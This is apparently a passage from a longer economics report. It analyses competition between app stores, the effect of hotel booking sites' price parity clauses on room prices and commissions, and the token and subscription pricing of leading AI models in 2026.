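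Rival stores have better prospects with apps that are expensive to run, such as AI apps that pay for computing each time someone uses them. Developers of these apps charge less where the commission is lower, which gives users a reason to install store B. In a numerical example, store A charges a 73% commission and store B charges 46%. The average is 72%, compared with 74% under monopoly. The two cases also assume different costs for developers, so competition may not fully explain this small fall.

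Letting developers take payment on their own websites works better in the model, because A has to lower its commission to keep their business. In a later version of *App Store Competition*, Llanes and Madio (2026) find that this helps developers and leads to more apps, but can raise app prices. Prices are more likely to fall if developers keep both payment options and charge less on the website. This fits the American evidence so far. Most apps that sent users elsewhere to pay kept or raised their prices, and those that cut their prices offered several ways to pay.

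These results assume that the store earns nothing from outside payments. But Apple and Google charge 10% to 25% on them under the schedules above, which weakens the pressure to lower the main commission. Apple also takes 5% of sales in apps distributed outside its store in the EU. *Access Pricing for App Stores Under the DMA* (Crémer, Dinielli and colleagues, 2025) argues that the fee for access by rival stores should be zero because any such fee hinders competition.

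Spiegel (2026), in comments on *App Store Competition*, asks why the model focuses on commissions rather than on users' welfare. Users who choose B for its exclusive content are better off even if B charges the same commission as A. Lower commissions can also hurt users. Chang and Miller describe a model by Anderson and Bedre Defolie in which a company that has to lower its app commission charges more for its phones.

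Few Europeans have installed rival stores, as the model would predict, but fees and warning screens could also explain this. The United States is about to provide a stronger test. A three-year court order now requires Google to carry rival stores inside Google Play and, by default, give them access to its full catalogue of apps, according to Law360's *'No Time To Waste' On Google Antitrust Reports, Judge Says*. In August, the judge also gave Google a week to remove extra steps and warnings that made those stores harder to install (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge orders Google to make rival app stores easy to install*).

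The economist Nancy Rose advised the court that the now-abandoned settlement was unlikely to help rivals catch up quickly, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in *Google and Epic Cancel Settlement, Third-Party App Stores* (Tsai, 2026). The court's order goes further than the settlement, but in Llanes and Madio's model even a slight inconvenience keeps users from installing a store that sells the same apps at the same prices.

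## Hotel booking sites and price parity clauses

In Llanes and Madio's model, a rival app store attracts few users because developers choose to charge the same price in both stores. Hotels often had no such choice, because for about two decades Booking.com's contracts in Europe contained parity clauses, which stopped hotels from offering lower prices elsewhere. Several countries banned the clauses years before the European Union did, and economists used the differences in timing to measure the effect of the bans. Room prices fell slightly after the bans, but commissions hardly changed.

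### Commissions and paid placement

Booking.com usually charges hotels 15% to 25% of the room price, depending on property type, location and any extra services (Mantovani, Piga and Reggiani, 2021, *Online Platform Price Parity Clauses*). *Price-Parity Clauses for Hotel Room Booking* (Ennis, Ivaldi and Lagos, 2023) puts the commissions of booking sites in general at 10% to 20%. Borck and colleagues' list of marketplaces had Airbnb in a similar range in 2020, but Airbnb has often split its fee between host and guest, so the host's share alone is not comparable with a hotel commission.

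These ranges hide large differences between hotels. Mantovani and colleagues note that Marriott negotiated a rate below 10% with Expedia, Booking.com's main rival. Independent and mid-priced hotels pay as much as 25% to 30%, according to an industry expert who supports a lawsuit against Booking.com and is cited in Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish hotels join 3 billion euro suit against Booking*.

Some of the commission buys a better position in the search results rather than the basic service. Suppose a hotel with a base rate of 15% agrees to pay 18% for a higher position. If its neighbours do the same, nobody moves up and everyone pays 18%. A comparison of base rates would not show the increase. Travellers may not know about these payments. In October 2026 the European Commission was investigating whether Booking.com makes clear which providers have paid to appear first, according to RTVE's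 *Bruselas investiga si Booking combate las estafas y los anuncios fraudulentos* (2026).

Hotels' willingness to pay the commission is weak evidence that it is reasonable. A hotel can never sell last night's empty room, as Walsroder Zeitung's *Booking.com* points out. If cleaning and breakfast cost €20, filling an otherwise empty room for €100 at a 25% commission still earns the hotel €55.

### How a parity clause protects a commission

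A wide parity clause forbids a hotel from offering a lower price anywhere else, including on rival booking sites, its own website or over the phone. A narrow clause allows lower prices on rival sites and offline, but not on the hotel's public website. The narrow clause that Booking.com adopted across the EU in 2015 also let hotels give discounts to members of their loyalty programmes.

Suppose a hotel charges €100 for a room on an established site that takes a 15% commission, and a new site opens that takes 10%.

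| Where the guest books | Guest pays | Commission | Hotel keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established site | €100 | €15.00 | €85.00 |
| New site, under a wide clause | €100 | €10.00 | €90.00 |
| New site, if the hotel may offer a discount | €97 | €9.70 | €87.30 |
| Hotel's own website | €100 | none | €100.00 |

Under a wide clause, a new site that charges hotels a third less than the usual commission gains no bookings, because travellers see the same price on both sites and stay with the one they know. If the hotel could list the room on the new site for €97, the guest would save €3, the hotel would keep an extra €2.30, and the new site would win business from the old one.

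The clause also protects the established site from losing bookings when it raises its commission. If the commission rose to 20%, a hotel free to set its own prices would have to charge €106.25 on that site to keep its €85, and many guests would book elsewhere. Under a wide clause, the hotel has to accept less money or raise its price everywhere. Edelman and Wright use the same mechanism to explain card fees.

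A narrow clause may not solve this problem. It lets the hotel list the room for €97 on the new site, but the price on the hotel's own website has to stay at €100. The hotel gains €2.30 from each guest who moves from the established site and loses €12.70 on each guest who would otherwise have booked direct. The discount loses money if one direct guest switches for every five who move from the established site. Germany's competition authority objected to narrow clauses because they gave hotels too little incentive to vary their prices between sites.

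### Room prices after the bans

In April 2015, the French, Italian and Swedish competition authorities accepted Booking.com's offer to replace its wide clauses with narrow ones, and the change took effect across the EU that July. France banned both kinds of clause in August 2015. Germany's authority ordered Booking.com to drop its narrow clause from early 2016, and Austria, Italy and Belgium passed bans over the next two and a half years.

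*Evaluation of best price clauses in online hotel bookings* (Hunold, Kesler and colleagues, 2018) studied the German order using prices for nearly 30,000 hotels in several countries, collected from the comparison site Kayak between January 2016 and January 2017. After Booking.com dropped its narrow clause, German chain hotels more often had their lowest price on their own websites, and hotels offered rooms on Booking.com more often. The clause had therefore affected hotels' pricing, although the study does not show whether travellers paid less on average.

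Mantovani and colleagues compared Booking.com prices at 343 hotels in Corsica, which the French ban covered, with prices at 465 hotels in nearby Sardinia, in Italy, where narrow clauses remained legal until 2017. A program recorded the price of the same room and night at several dates before the stay. For stays in September and October 2015, prices in Corsica fell by 2.6% relative to Sardinia (standard error 0.9). A year later the difference was 1.6%, with a standard error of 1.6, so the true difference could easily have been zero. Sardinian hotels had been free to charge less on rival sites since July 2015, so these figures mainly measure the effect of ending the narrow clause and exclude most of any effect of ending the wide one.

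Some hotels may have cut prices by more than the average. Prices at three-star hotels in Corsica were about 12% lower after a year, which would have saved their guests €11 million to €13 million in a season. This estimate is shaky because its margin of error runs from about 1% to 23%, and because Mantovani and colleagues tested ten groups of hotels, so one large result could be due to chance. However, it is consistent with the short-run results, in which three-star and four-star hotels also made larger cuts than the average.

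The prices listed on a website can differ from what guests pay. Ennis and colleagues obtained records of about 1.6 million bookings a year from several hotel chains, covering every Tuesday in 2014 and 2016. They calculated how often a hotel's own website was cheaper than the large booking sites by at least a set margin, such as 5%. After the EU changes, this became 8 to 21 percentage points more common at mid-priced and luxury hotels, and 3 to 11 points less common at budget hotels. The increase at the more expensive hotels remained when they were compared with hotels outside the EU.

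Most of the effect came from the switch to narrow clauses. The full bans in France and Germany added little, except at mid-priced German hotels. Chains could easily use the narrow clause's exception for loyalty programmes, which may explain why they gained so little from a full ban. An independent hotel without such a programme might have gained more. The measure is only the gap between two prices, so it would also rise if the booking sites became more expensive while hotels' own prices stayed the same.

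Ma, Mantovani and colleagues, in *The Price Effects of Prohibiting Price Parity Clauses*, studied the French ban using data from three global hotel groups. They found no significant change in prices on hotel websites or booking sites, but a significant fall on channels that other consumers cannot see, such as direct offline bookings. A plausible explanation is that hotels hid their discounts from booking sites for fear of retaliation, since the sites can check a published price far more easily than a quote over the phone.

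Klopack and Pierri (2026), in *Broad and Narrow Price Parity Agreements*, cover all these channels together. They used average daily prices from a hotel survey in 13 European and 7 American cities between 2012 and 2018. For each change in the rules, they built a comparison group from unaffected cities, weighted so that its prices before the change tracked those of the affected cities. Prices fell by 1.7% after the EU-wide switch to narrow clauses and by 1.3% in Germany, where the rules changed several times. Full bans lowered prices by a further 4% in Austria and 2.9% in Italy. The estimates for France and Belgium were small and imprecise, although a simpler method gave a 5.1% fall for France.

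Price cuts of this size matter to travellers but are small compared with a commission of 15% or more. They can also happen without commissions falling, because a hotel can fund a discount on its own website from the commission it avoids.

### Why commissions barely moved

In 2017, European competition authorities reported on a joint monitoring exercise that surveyed 16,000 hotels in ten countries. It found only minor changes in commissions, according to Mantovani and colleagues. An earlier version of Hunold and colleagues' paper, *Evaluation of best price clauses in hotel booking*, also says that the sites had apparently kept their standard commission rates. A European Commission study of hotel distribution, published in 2022, found no significant change in competition since 2016, even in countries that had banned price parity clauses.

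Many hotels did not use their new freedom, and some were unaware of it. *Parity agreements and theories of harm in the hotel booking sector*, by the economics consultancy Oxera, reports that nearly 80% of hotels in the 2017 survey said they had not knowingly charged different prices on different booking sites. A new site gains nothing from a low commission if hotels keep their prices equal out of habit. But the hotels' answers may understate the change. Ennis and colleagues report that 40% of hotels said they undercut the booking sites, and that price data from the same exercise showed larger differences between sites after the reforms, relative to Canada.

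Other hotels had reason to avoid discounts. Mantovani and colleagues describe how booking sites began ranking hotels lower if they charged less elsewhere, a practice the industry calls "dimming". Suppose a hotel lists its room for €95 on its own website and persuades ten guests to book there instead of paying €100 through a site that takes 15%. It gains €10 on each booking, or €100 in total. If its lower ranking then leads to five fewer bookings, each worth €65 after commission and the €20 cost of serving the guest, it loses €325. A ranking penalty can thus discourage hotels from charging less elsewhere, as a parity clause would, without appearing in any contract.

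Travellers' habits strengthen the sites' position. Research by Cazaubiel and colleagues, cited by Mantovani and colleagues, suggests that travellers are loyal to their booking site and switch hotels more readily than they switch ways of booking. A hotel that raises its price on Booking.com to reflect the commission will therefore lose many guests to nearby hotels rather than gain them on its own website. Shops face a similar problem when they consider refusing a popular card.

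Hotels with other ways to reach guests did better. Chain hotels in Corsica and Sardinia sold rooms through six channels on average, and independent hotels through fewer than four. The chains also have well-known names and their own booking systems. Booking.com offered small hotels tools for building websites and setting prices, which helped them but may have made them more dependent on the company. Averages and standard rates can leave out the discounts that large chains negotiate privately.

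Commissions may also have stayed the same because competition had already pushed them down to the sites' costs. In that case, the parity clauses were doing no harm, and banning them would not have lowered commissions. Marriott's rate is some evidence against this, because it suggests that Expedia can profitably serve at least one large customer for less than 10%. But a chain brings many bookings at once, and smaller hotels may have to cover more of a site's fixed costs.

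Profits also do not show whether booking sites' fees reflect market power or value. Booking's operating margin is about twice that of Spain's large hotel groups, according to Economía Digital's *El margen operativo de Booking dobla a las grandes hoteleras españolas* (2026). But running buildings involves different costs from running software, so the margins would differ even if both kinds of company faced fierce competition.

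Booking.com's position is better evidence of market power. It had 65.6% of the European booking-site market in 2017, and together with Expedia and the German site HRS it had about 86%. In September 2026, an EU court upheld the European Commission's decision to stop Booking from buying the flight-booking company Etraveli. The Commission had argued that the purchase would strengthen Booking's dominant position among hotel booking sites (Ponce de León (2026), in *La justicia europea confirma la prohibición a Booking para comprar el operador*). Together with the ranking penalties, this evidence makes market power the more likely reason for steady commissions. None of the studies of the bans compares commissions with the sites' costs, so they cannot show how far above the competitive level the commissions are.

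### The free-advertising defence

Booking sites say they need parity clauses to stop hotels from using them as free advertising. A traveller might compare hotels on Booking.com, choose a room at €100, and then book it for €90 on the hotel's website. The traveller saves €10, the hotel keeps €5 more than it would after a 15% commission, and Booking.com gets nothing for having brought them together. If enough people did this, the sites would have less reason to spend money on search tools and advertising, and travellers would find it harder to compare hotels.

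This argument supports narrow clauses better than wide ones. A narrow clause already prevents hotels from publicly undercutting the booking site on their own pages. Extending it to rival booking sites mainly protects one site from another that also spends money to find guests. Wang and Wright (2020), whose model Mantovani and colleagues summarise, conclude that narrow clauses may preserve competition between sites while still preventing free use of their search services.

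Klopack and Pierri's results on occupancy partly support the defence. Hotels that cut prices should normally fill more rooms. Occupancy rose by about one percentage point after the authorities weakened the clauses, but full bans had no consistent effect on occupancy, even though prices fell in some countries. Hotel revenue per room fell by 3% to 5% in several countries with full bans. One explanation is that booking sites invested less once hotels could undercut them, so fewer travellers found the hotels.

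Between 2013 and 2019, the sites' share of hotel bookings also grew much more slowly in countries with full bans. This suggests that some guests moved to direct booking, but it does not show that they had first used the sites to find a hotel. Some may have gone straight to a hotel they already knew because it now offered a better price. Klopack and Pierri did not measure the sites' spending on search or advertising, and the occupancy estimates are too mixed to show that the sites cut this spending.

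Hunold and colleagues found that hotels offered rooms on Booking.com more often when the clause did not apply, which is evidence against the most pessimistic version of the defence. Hotels that can charge less on their own websites have less to lose from also listing on Booking.com, so the site may end up with a better selection. A German court overturned the ban on Booking.com's narrow clause in 2019, partly because it accepted the concern about free use, but Germany's Federal Court of Justice disallowed the clause again in 2021.

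Parity could also help consumers by limiting the fees intermediaries charge. *Optional Intermediaries and Pricing Restraints* (Liu, Niu and White, 2021) models a single intermediary that offers its users a convenience worth b per purchase. If the seller can charge those users more, it will accept any fee up to b. If it has to charge everyone the same price, passing on the fee drives away direct customers too, so it will accept only a lower fee. Under certain conditions, requiring equal prices leaves consumers as a group better off.

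The model has only one intermediary, so it leaves out the main objection to wide clauses, that they stop a cheaper rival from winning customers. The model is more relevant to narrow clauses, especially where one site has little competition. The paper also acknowledges that equal prices can lead too many people to join the intermediary, as Edelman and Wright argue.

Regulators could regulate booking sites' commissions instead of banning price parity clauses. Gomes and Mantovani (2020) consider this option in *Regulating Platform Fees under Price Parity*, because booking sites give travellers useful information but also raise hotels' costs. Alternatively, sites could charge hotels for clicks or listings as well as completed bookings, so that they earn something from travellers who search on the site and book elsewhere.

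### Court rulings and compensation claims

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, considered the free-advertising defence in September 2024. German hotels had sought compensation for the parity clauses, and Booking.com responded by asking an Amsterdam court to declare the clauses lawful. The Amsterdam court asked the Court of Justice whether they were ancillary restraints. *Dutch Torpedo at Work* (Heinz, 2024) explains that the case depended on the existing test for such restraints. A restriction escapes the EU's ban on anticompetitive agreements if a legitimate business could not operate without it and it goes no further than necessary.

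The Court of Justice ruled that neither wide nor narrow parity clauses had been shown to be objectively necessary, as Cyprus Mail's *Booking.com's price curbs on hotels may hinder competition, EU top court says* (2024) reports. Booking sites had kept operating in countries that banned the clauses, which made it hard to argue that the sites needed them. The judgment removed a possible exemption but left national courts to decide whether the clauses had restricted competition or harmed any particular hotel.

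By then Booking.com was abandoning the clauses in Europe. The Digital Markets Act, which also forced Apple to change its terms, bans the largest platforms from using wide or narrow clauses, or other commercial measures with an equivalent effect. Those measures could include ranking penalties for hotels that offer lower prices elsewhere. The law applies only in the European Economic Area, and parity clauses survive in much of the rest of the world, according to Hospitality Net's *Europe Killed the Parity Clause. Parity Didn't Die*.

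Spain's competition authority fined Booking.com €413 million in July 2024 for abusing a dominant position. It objected to the company's terms for hotels, including a ban on offering lower prices on their own websites, and to practices that made it harder for rival booking sites to compete. Booking.com said it would appeal. More than 1,300 hotels have since claimed €400 million over the parity clauses in Spain (Economía Digital, *Más de 1.300 hoteles reclaman 400 millones a Booking en una macrodemanda*, 2026), or roughly €300,000 per hotel.

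A much larger case before the Amsterdam District Court concerns parity clauses that Booking.com enforced from 2004 until it dropped them in 2024 (Corry (2026), in *10,000 Hotels join HOTREC compensation claim against Booking over parity contract clauses*). The last group of hotels joined on 30 October 2026, bringing the total to 18,135, and the first hearing should be in 2027, according to vimatisko.gr's *Booking.com* (2026). The hotels' side has suggested losses of several billion euros. Booking.com rejects the accusations (Jacobsen (2026), in *Over 18.000 hoteller lægger sag an mod hotelportal*).

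To win compensation, the hotels will have to show what commission they would have paid without the clauses. Booking.com can point out that commissions barely changed after the early bans. The hotels can reply that ranking penalties and travellers' habits kept commissions high, but a court may not award damages for those separate causes in a case about parity clauses.

Courts will also have to decide who bore the cost. In Britain, a former legal director of the competition authority plans a £2 billion claim on behalf of consumers, who allegedly paid inflated prices for accommodation (Law360's *Booking.com Faces £2B Collective Claim Over Inflated Prices*). As in the British case against Apple, the answer depends on how much of any excess commission the hotels passed on in room prices. Greater pass-through strengthens the consumers' claim and weakens the hotels', although hotels also lost profit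 on any guests the higher prices drove away.

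## Price lists of the leading AI models in 2026

Model providers, such as OpenAI, which makes the GPT models behind ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, develop AI models and sell access to them. They are more like hotels than booking sites, because they produce what they sell. With card fees, the problem is that shoppers choose the card and shops pay for it. This problem mostly doesn't arise with AI models, because the business that chooses a model usually also pays for it, so the model's value to that business limits its price.

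Other lessons from intermediaries still apply. Training a model is a large fixed cost, so a high markup need not bring any economic profit. Rivals can watch each other's list prices (published prices before discounts) and keep their own high without an agreement. Customers who face the same list price can end up paying very different amounts, as companies did when they went public at the standard 7% fee.

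Providers also sell through real intermediaries. ModelIndex.ai's *Claude Fable 5.2 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists Anthropic's top model at the same price from Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google. This is weak evidence about competition between the four, since all of them sell one company's product. On Microsoft's cloud, for example, Anthropic calculates the bill at its own standard rates.

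### How the bill adds up

Providers charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Each model has separate prices per million tokens for fresh input, which the model reads for the first time, and for output, which includes the reasoning it writes before answering. A third, much lower price covers cache reads, in which the model reuses text it has already processed.

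Cache reads matter most for agents, AI systems that work through a task in many steps and reread the whole conversation so far at each one. Suppose a coding session has 67 steps, and each adds 1,500 tokens of fresh input and 750 of output. The agent rereads 2,250 tokens at the second step, 4,500 at the third and 148,500 at the last. In total, it rereads about 5 million tokens, although the conversation is only about 150,000 tokens long.

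Two such sessions use roughly 10 million tokens of cache reads, 0.2 million of fresh input and 0.1 million of output. In early September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, but Anthropic charged $0.25 per million for cache reads while OpenAI charged $1.

| | Million tokens | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
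|---|---|---|---|
| Cache reads | 10 | $2.50 | $10.00 |
| Fresh input | 0.2 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Output | 0.1 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Total | | $9.50 | $17.00 |

The same job cost 79% more on Astra, even though the two prices most people compare were identical. Both companies also charged 25% extra to store text for reuse, which would have added the same amount to each bill.

A customer who reused no text would have paid the same for the same number of tokens with either model, unless the prompts were very long. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists double the usual input price for prompts over 272,000 tokens, while Anthropic's *Pricing* lists the standard rate for prompts of up to a million. A 300,000-token prompt with no reused text therefore cost $6 on Astra and $3 on Fable.

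The match in September was probably not a coincidence. Anthropic's previous model, Fable 5, had cost $10, $50 and $1 since June. OpenAI launched Astra at the same three prices on 3 September, two days after Anthropic cut its price for cache reads. OpenAI may have based its prices on Fable 5's.

### Price changes since June

The price changes up to the end of September come from Woolf (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, and later changes come from the companies' own price pages. Prices are in dollars per million tokens. The last column shows what the coding job above would cost at these prices.

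| Date (2026) | Model | Input | Output | Cache read | Coding job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 | 30 | 0.50 | $9.00 |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Luna | 1 | 6 | 0.10 | $1.80 |
| 30 June | Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | $3.40 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 5 | 25 | 0.50 | $8.50 |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna (price cut) | 0.20 | 1.20 | 0.02 | $0.36 |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol (promotion) | 4 | 20 | 0.40 | $6.80 |
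| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | 10 | 50 | 0.25 | $9.50 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 50 | 1 | $17.00 |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 20 | 0.20 | $4.80 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | $3.40 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.01 | $0.17 |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | 2 | 10 | 0.10 | $2.40 |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 8 | 40 | 0.20 | $7.60 |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 8 | 40 | 0.40 | $9.60 |
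| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Sol | 2 | 10 | 0.10 | $2.40 |
| 30 November (as listed) | Gemini 4 Neon | 3 | 15 | 0.15 | $3.60 |
| 1 December (scheduled) | Gemini 4 Carbon | 4 | 20 | 0.20 | $4.80 |

Fable and Astra are the companies' most expensive general models. Opus and Sol are for everyday work, and Luna is a small, cheap model. Google makes the two Gemini models.

Woolf estimates that the September cut in the price of cache reads made Fable 70% to 75% cheaper for coding, because cache reads make up 96% to 99% of token use. This estimate is probably too high. In the example, cache reads are 97% of the tokens but were only 59% of the bill at the old price, so the cut lowers the bill by 44%.

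By late November, the list prices had settled at a few levels. GPT-6.2 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 cost $2 for input and $10 for output. Claude Opus 5.5 and Meta's Muse Wonder cost $4 and $20, the price Google had scheduled for Gemini 4 Carbon. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra cost $8 and $40. Output costs five times as much as input on all of these models, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google add 10% for customers who want their data processed in a particular region.

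The costs of such different models are unlikely to line up this neatly. The companies have more likely settled on customary numbers, as investment banks did with 7%. In June, OpenAI had charged six times as much for output with its GPT-5.6 models. But the habit has not kept prices up, and most of the models are cheaper now than they were then.

### Tokens per task and success rates

The amount of work a token represents varies by model, because some models need more tokens to finish a task and each company divides text into tokens in its own way. According to eesel AI's *Claude Fable 5.1 pricing*, the same text produces about 30% more tokens on Anthropic's recent models than on its older ones, so a customer who moves to a newer model at the same list price pays about 30% more for the same text.

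Users can also choose how much effort a model puts into reasoning, which changes the number of output tokens. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, compares costs on FrontierCode 2.0, a test of whether code is good enough to add to real software projects. Fable 5.2 averaged $6.72 per task at its "high" setting. Opus 5.5 scored nearly the same at its maximum setting but averaged $12.82 per task. Its input and output tokens cost half as much as Fable's, so it must have used roughly two to four times as many. At its maximum setting, Fable cost $44.70 per task and scored lower than at the next setting down.

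OpenAI reports an even larger cost difference between two models with the same input and output list prices. It says GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points at 5% of the cost on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). OpenAI chose which test to highlight, and effort settings may account for much of the gap, since they alone changed Fable's cost almost sevenfold on FrontierCode. Even so, when the cost per task differs twentyfold, equal list prices are nearly irrelevant for this kind of work.

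The cheapest attempt is not always the cheapest way to get a working result. If customers can repeat a failed task with the same chance of success each time, the expected cost of one success is

(c + r)/s

where c is the model's charge per attempt, r is the cost of checking the result and s is the success rate. Suppose one model costs $6 and succeeds half the time, while another costs $9 and succeeds 90% of the time. With free checking, a success costs $12 on the first and $10 on the second. If an engineer spends $20 worth of time checking each attempt, the figures become $52 and $32. A provider with a better model can therefore charge more per token and still be the cheaper choice.

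### Why prices fell

If rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic caused the price cuts, each company should have responded quickly to the other, especially where the other was cheaper. This happened several times. On 22 September, Anthropic set the cache-read price for Opus 5.5 at 5% of its input price, and a week later OpenAI moved its Sol model to the same 5%. On 9 November, Anthropic priced Fable 5.2 below Astra, by 20% on input and output and by 80% on cache reads. OpenAI released its next Astra eight days later, and *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026) notes that it matched Fable's new input and output prices.

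The companies had reason to respond, because customers can leave easily. Woolf describes how programmers can try another model by changing one setting. *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (Forlini, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI's coding product had gained on Anthropic's because it was cheaper. Anthropic's growth had also slowed in the third quarter, shortly before its planned sale of shares to the public.

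The releases on 22 September are weaker evidence of rivalry. OpenAI and Anthropic announced their cheaper models within hours of each other, so neither had much time to react to the other's price. They may have anticipated each other, or both may have been responding to something else.

These price cuts are hard to reconcile with strategic pricing, even though the market had few leading providers, public prices and constant sales, which all make such pricing easier. Anthropic cut Fable's price although it could have expected OpenAI to match the new price.

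Cheap models from China are another likely cause of the price cuts. If so, prices should have fallen most on the models that are easiest to replace, and OpenAI's prices fit this well. Between June and September, the cost of the coding job fell by 91% on Luna and 73% on Sol. On Astra it fell by 44% between September and November. When OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% in July, its own chart of quality against cost showed that, without the cut, Luna would have lost to a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Mills (2026), in *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier*, reports that a newer DeepSeek model had become the most used on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models. DeepSeek publishes its trained models so that others can run them. The next section compares the prices of such models with those of closed ones.

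Anthropic and OpenAI both said they were passing lower costs on to customers. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 needed less computing than Opus 5, and OpenAI cited improvements in how it stores text and runs its models, as Nolan (2026) reports in *What AI slowdown?*. This explanation is plausible, and shared technical progress could explain why both cut prices on the same day. But neither company published cost figures, and even a monopolist would normally pass on part of a saving.

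OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% 34 days after its release. If the cost of running the model had not changed, either the new input price of 20 cents was below marginal cost or at least 80% of the original $1 price was markup. A sharp fall in cost would weaken this conclusion, but lower costs alone seem unlikely to explain such a large price cut within five weeks.

Higher spending after a price cut is not evidence against market power either. Mills cites a report in which Citadel Securities, a trading firm, found that cheaper tokens had led to more use and higher total spending on AI. A monopolist charging its most profitable price would also sell enough extra after a cut to raise its revenue. It doesn't cut further because the extra revenue wouldn't cover the cost of the extra sales. If its costs fall, it can therefore raise its profit by cutting its price, even without a rival.

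If companies were selling below cost to win customers, their prices would show temporary discounts, followed by rises once customers had settled in. Google's prices come closest to this pattern. Google Cloud offered Gemini 4 Carbon at half price until 30 November, with the input price due to rise from $2 to $4 the next day, and it plans to double the price of several smaller Gemini models on 1 January 2027. Google's costs will not double overnight. If they stay the same, Google either lost money on each token it sold at the lower price or will have a markup of at least 50% of the higher price. It may have lost money, but this is not certain, because a company with spare computers may serve extra customers very cheaply.

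Prices do not always rise after a temporary discount. Anthropic introduced Sonnet 5 at a discount in June and planned to raise the price later, but in August it made the discount permanent. OpenAI's promotion on GPT-5.6 Sol was due to end on 30 November, but by then customers could buy newer Sol models for half as much.

Rivalry and Chinese competition best explain when the cuts came and why the cheapest models fell furthest. Lower costs probably made the cuts affordable. It is unknown whether any current prices are below cost, and the providers' overall losses don't settle the question because they include the cost of training future models. Nolan quotes Ara Kharazian, an economist at the business payments company Ramp, as saying that the price war is reducing the two companies' ability to profit from AI. That doesn't show that markups are now small, because they may have started very high.

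### Subscriptions at $20 and $200

Many people pay for AI by monthly subscription instead of by the token. In March 2026, Anthropic's individual plans ranged from $20 to $200 a month, and OpenAI's top plan also cost $200. Google cut its top plan from $250 to $200 in May, and Meta was considering one at $199.99, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Price War Is Great News for Consumers* (2026). Prices for the cheapest plans varied more. Google's fell from $7.99 to $4.99 in June, while Meta tested plans at $7.99 to $19.99.

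The real price of a plan depends on its usage limits as well as its monthly fee. Anthropic's $200 plan allows 20 times as much use as its $20 plan, so a customer who uses the full allowance pays half as much per unit as on the $20 plan. A company can also change its real price without changing the fee. When Anthropic released Opus 5.5, it raised usage limits, so subscribers got more use for the same money.

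PYMNTS cites an estimate that heavy users of the $200 monthly plan use $600 to $1,500 worth of tokens at Anthropic's per-token prices. It treats the difference as a subsidy, but whether Anthropic loses money on these users depends on its costs, not its list prices. If serving them costs 10% of the list price, Anthropic spends $60 to $150 a month on each and makes a profit. At 50%, it spends $300 to $750 and needs lighter users to make up the loss.

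### How a seller with market power would design the plans

*The Economics of Large Language Models* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin, 2025) derives the most profitable set of plans for a single seller. In the model, each user has many tasks, and spending more tokens on a task improves the result with diminishing returns. The seller cannot see how much each user values good results, so it has to offer plans that lead users to sort themselves through the plans they choose.

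The users' tasks may have nothing in common, but under the model's assumptions one number captures each user's demand. If someone values good results at w per task on a share s of all possible tasks, that number is

θ = w × s^(1 − α − β)

where α and β measure how strongly results respond to extra input and output tokens. Suppose α and β add up to 0.5. A lawyer who values results at 2 on a quarter of the tasks then has a θ of 2 × √0.25 = 1. So does a student who values them at 1 on every task. If the price equals marginal cost, both buy the same number of tokens and gain the same amount. The seller can therefore offer both the same allowance without asking what they use it for.

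The seller's main difficulty is that heavy users can buy the light users' plan. Suppose a light user would pay up to $20 for a small allowance. A heavy user would pay up to $60 for the small allowance and $240 for a large one. If the small plan costs $20, the heavy user gains $40 by choosing it, so the seller can charge no more than $200 for the large plan.

The seller could instead shrink the small plan until it is worth $15 to the light user and $40 to the heavy one, and charge $15 for it. The heavy user would then gain only $25 from choosing the small plan, so the seller could raise the price of the large plan to $215. The seller would lose $5 per light user and gain $15 per heavy user. The change would therefore be profitable if more than a quarter of customers are heavy users, or somewhat fewer once we count the savings from the smaller allowance.

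Bergemann and colleagues express the same trade-off in a formula. With two types of user, and when the seller cannot capture everything its service is worth to both, it chooses the light user's allowance as if that user valued results at

w_L − (f_H/f_L)(w_H − w_L)

where w_L and w_H are the light and heavy users' values per task, and f_L and f_H are their shares of all customers. If the values are $1 and $1.50 and a quarter of customers are heavy users, the seller acts as if the light user's value were 83 cents. If half are heavy users, the figure drops to 50 cents. Heavy users get the efficient number of tokens, the number at which one more would cost as much as it is worth. Light users get too few.

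*How should AI be priced?* (Toulouse School of Economics, 2026), in which Smolin explains a later version of the theory, says that the plans on sale resemble the ones it predicts, with heavy users paying more in total but possibly less per token. This fits Anthropic's plans but is weak evidence of market power, because competing mobile phone carriers and gyms also offer several plans. A theory with one seller also cannot explain why rivals with different costs and customers would all choose $200. Google's cut from $250 looks more like ordinary competition, and rivals can easily match a round number.

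Smolin also argues that the flat per-token prices for software developers suggest that providers are putting growth ahead of short-term profit. In the theory, the price that produces the most total value equals marginal cost and is the same for every token. But a flat price can also be well above marginal cost, so flatness alone is weak evidence of this strategy. Large customers may not pay a flat price, because Anthropic privately negotiates volume discounts with them.

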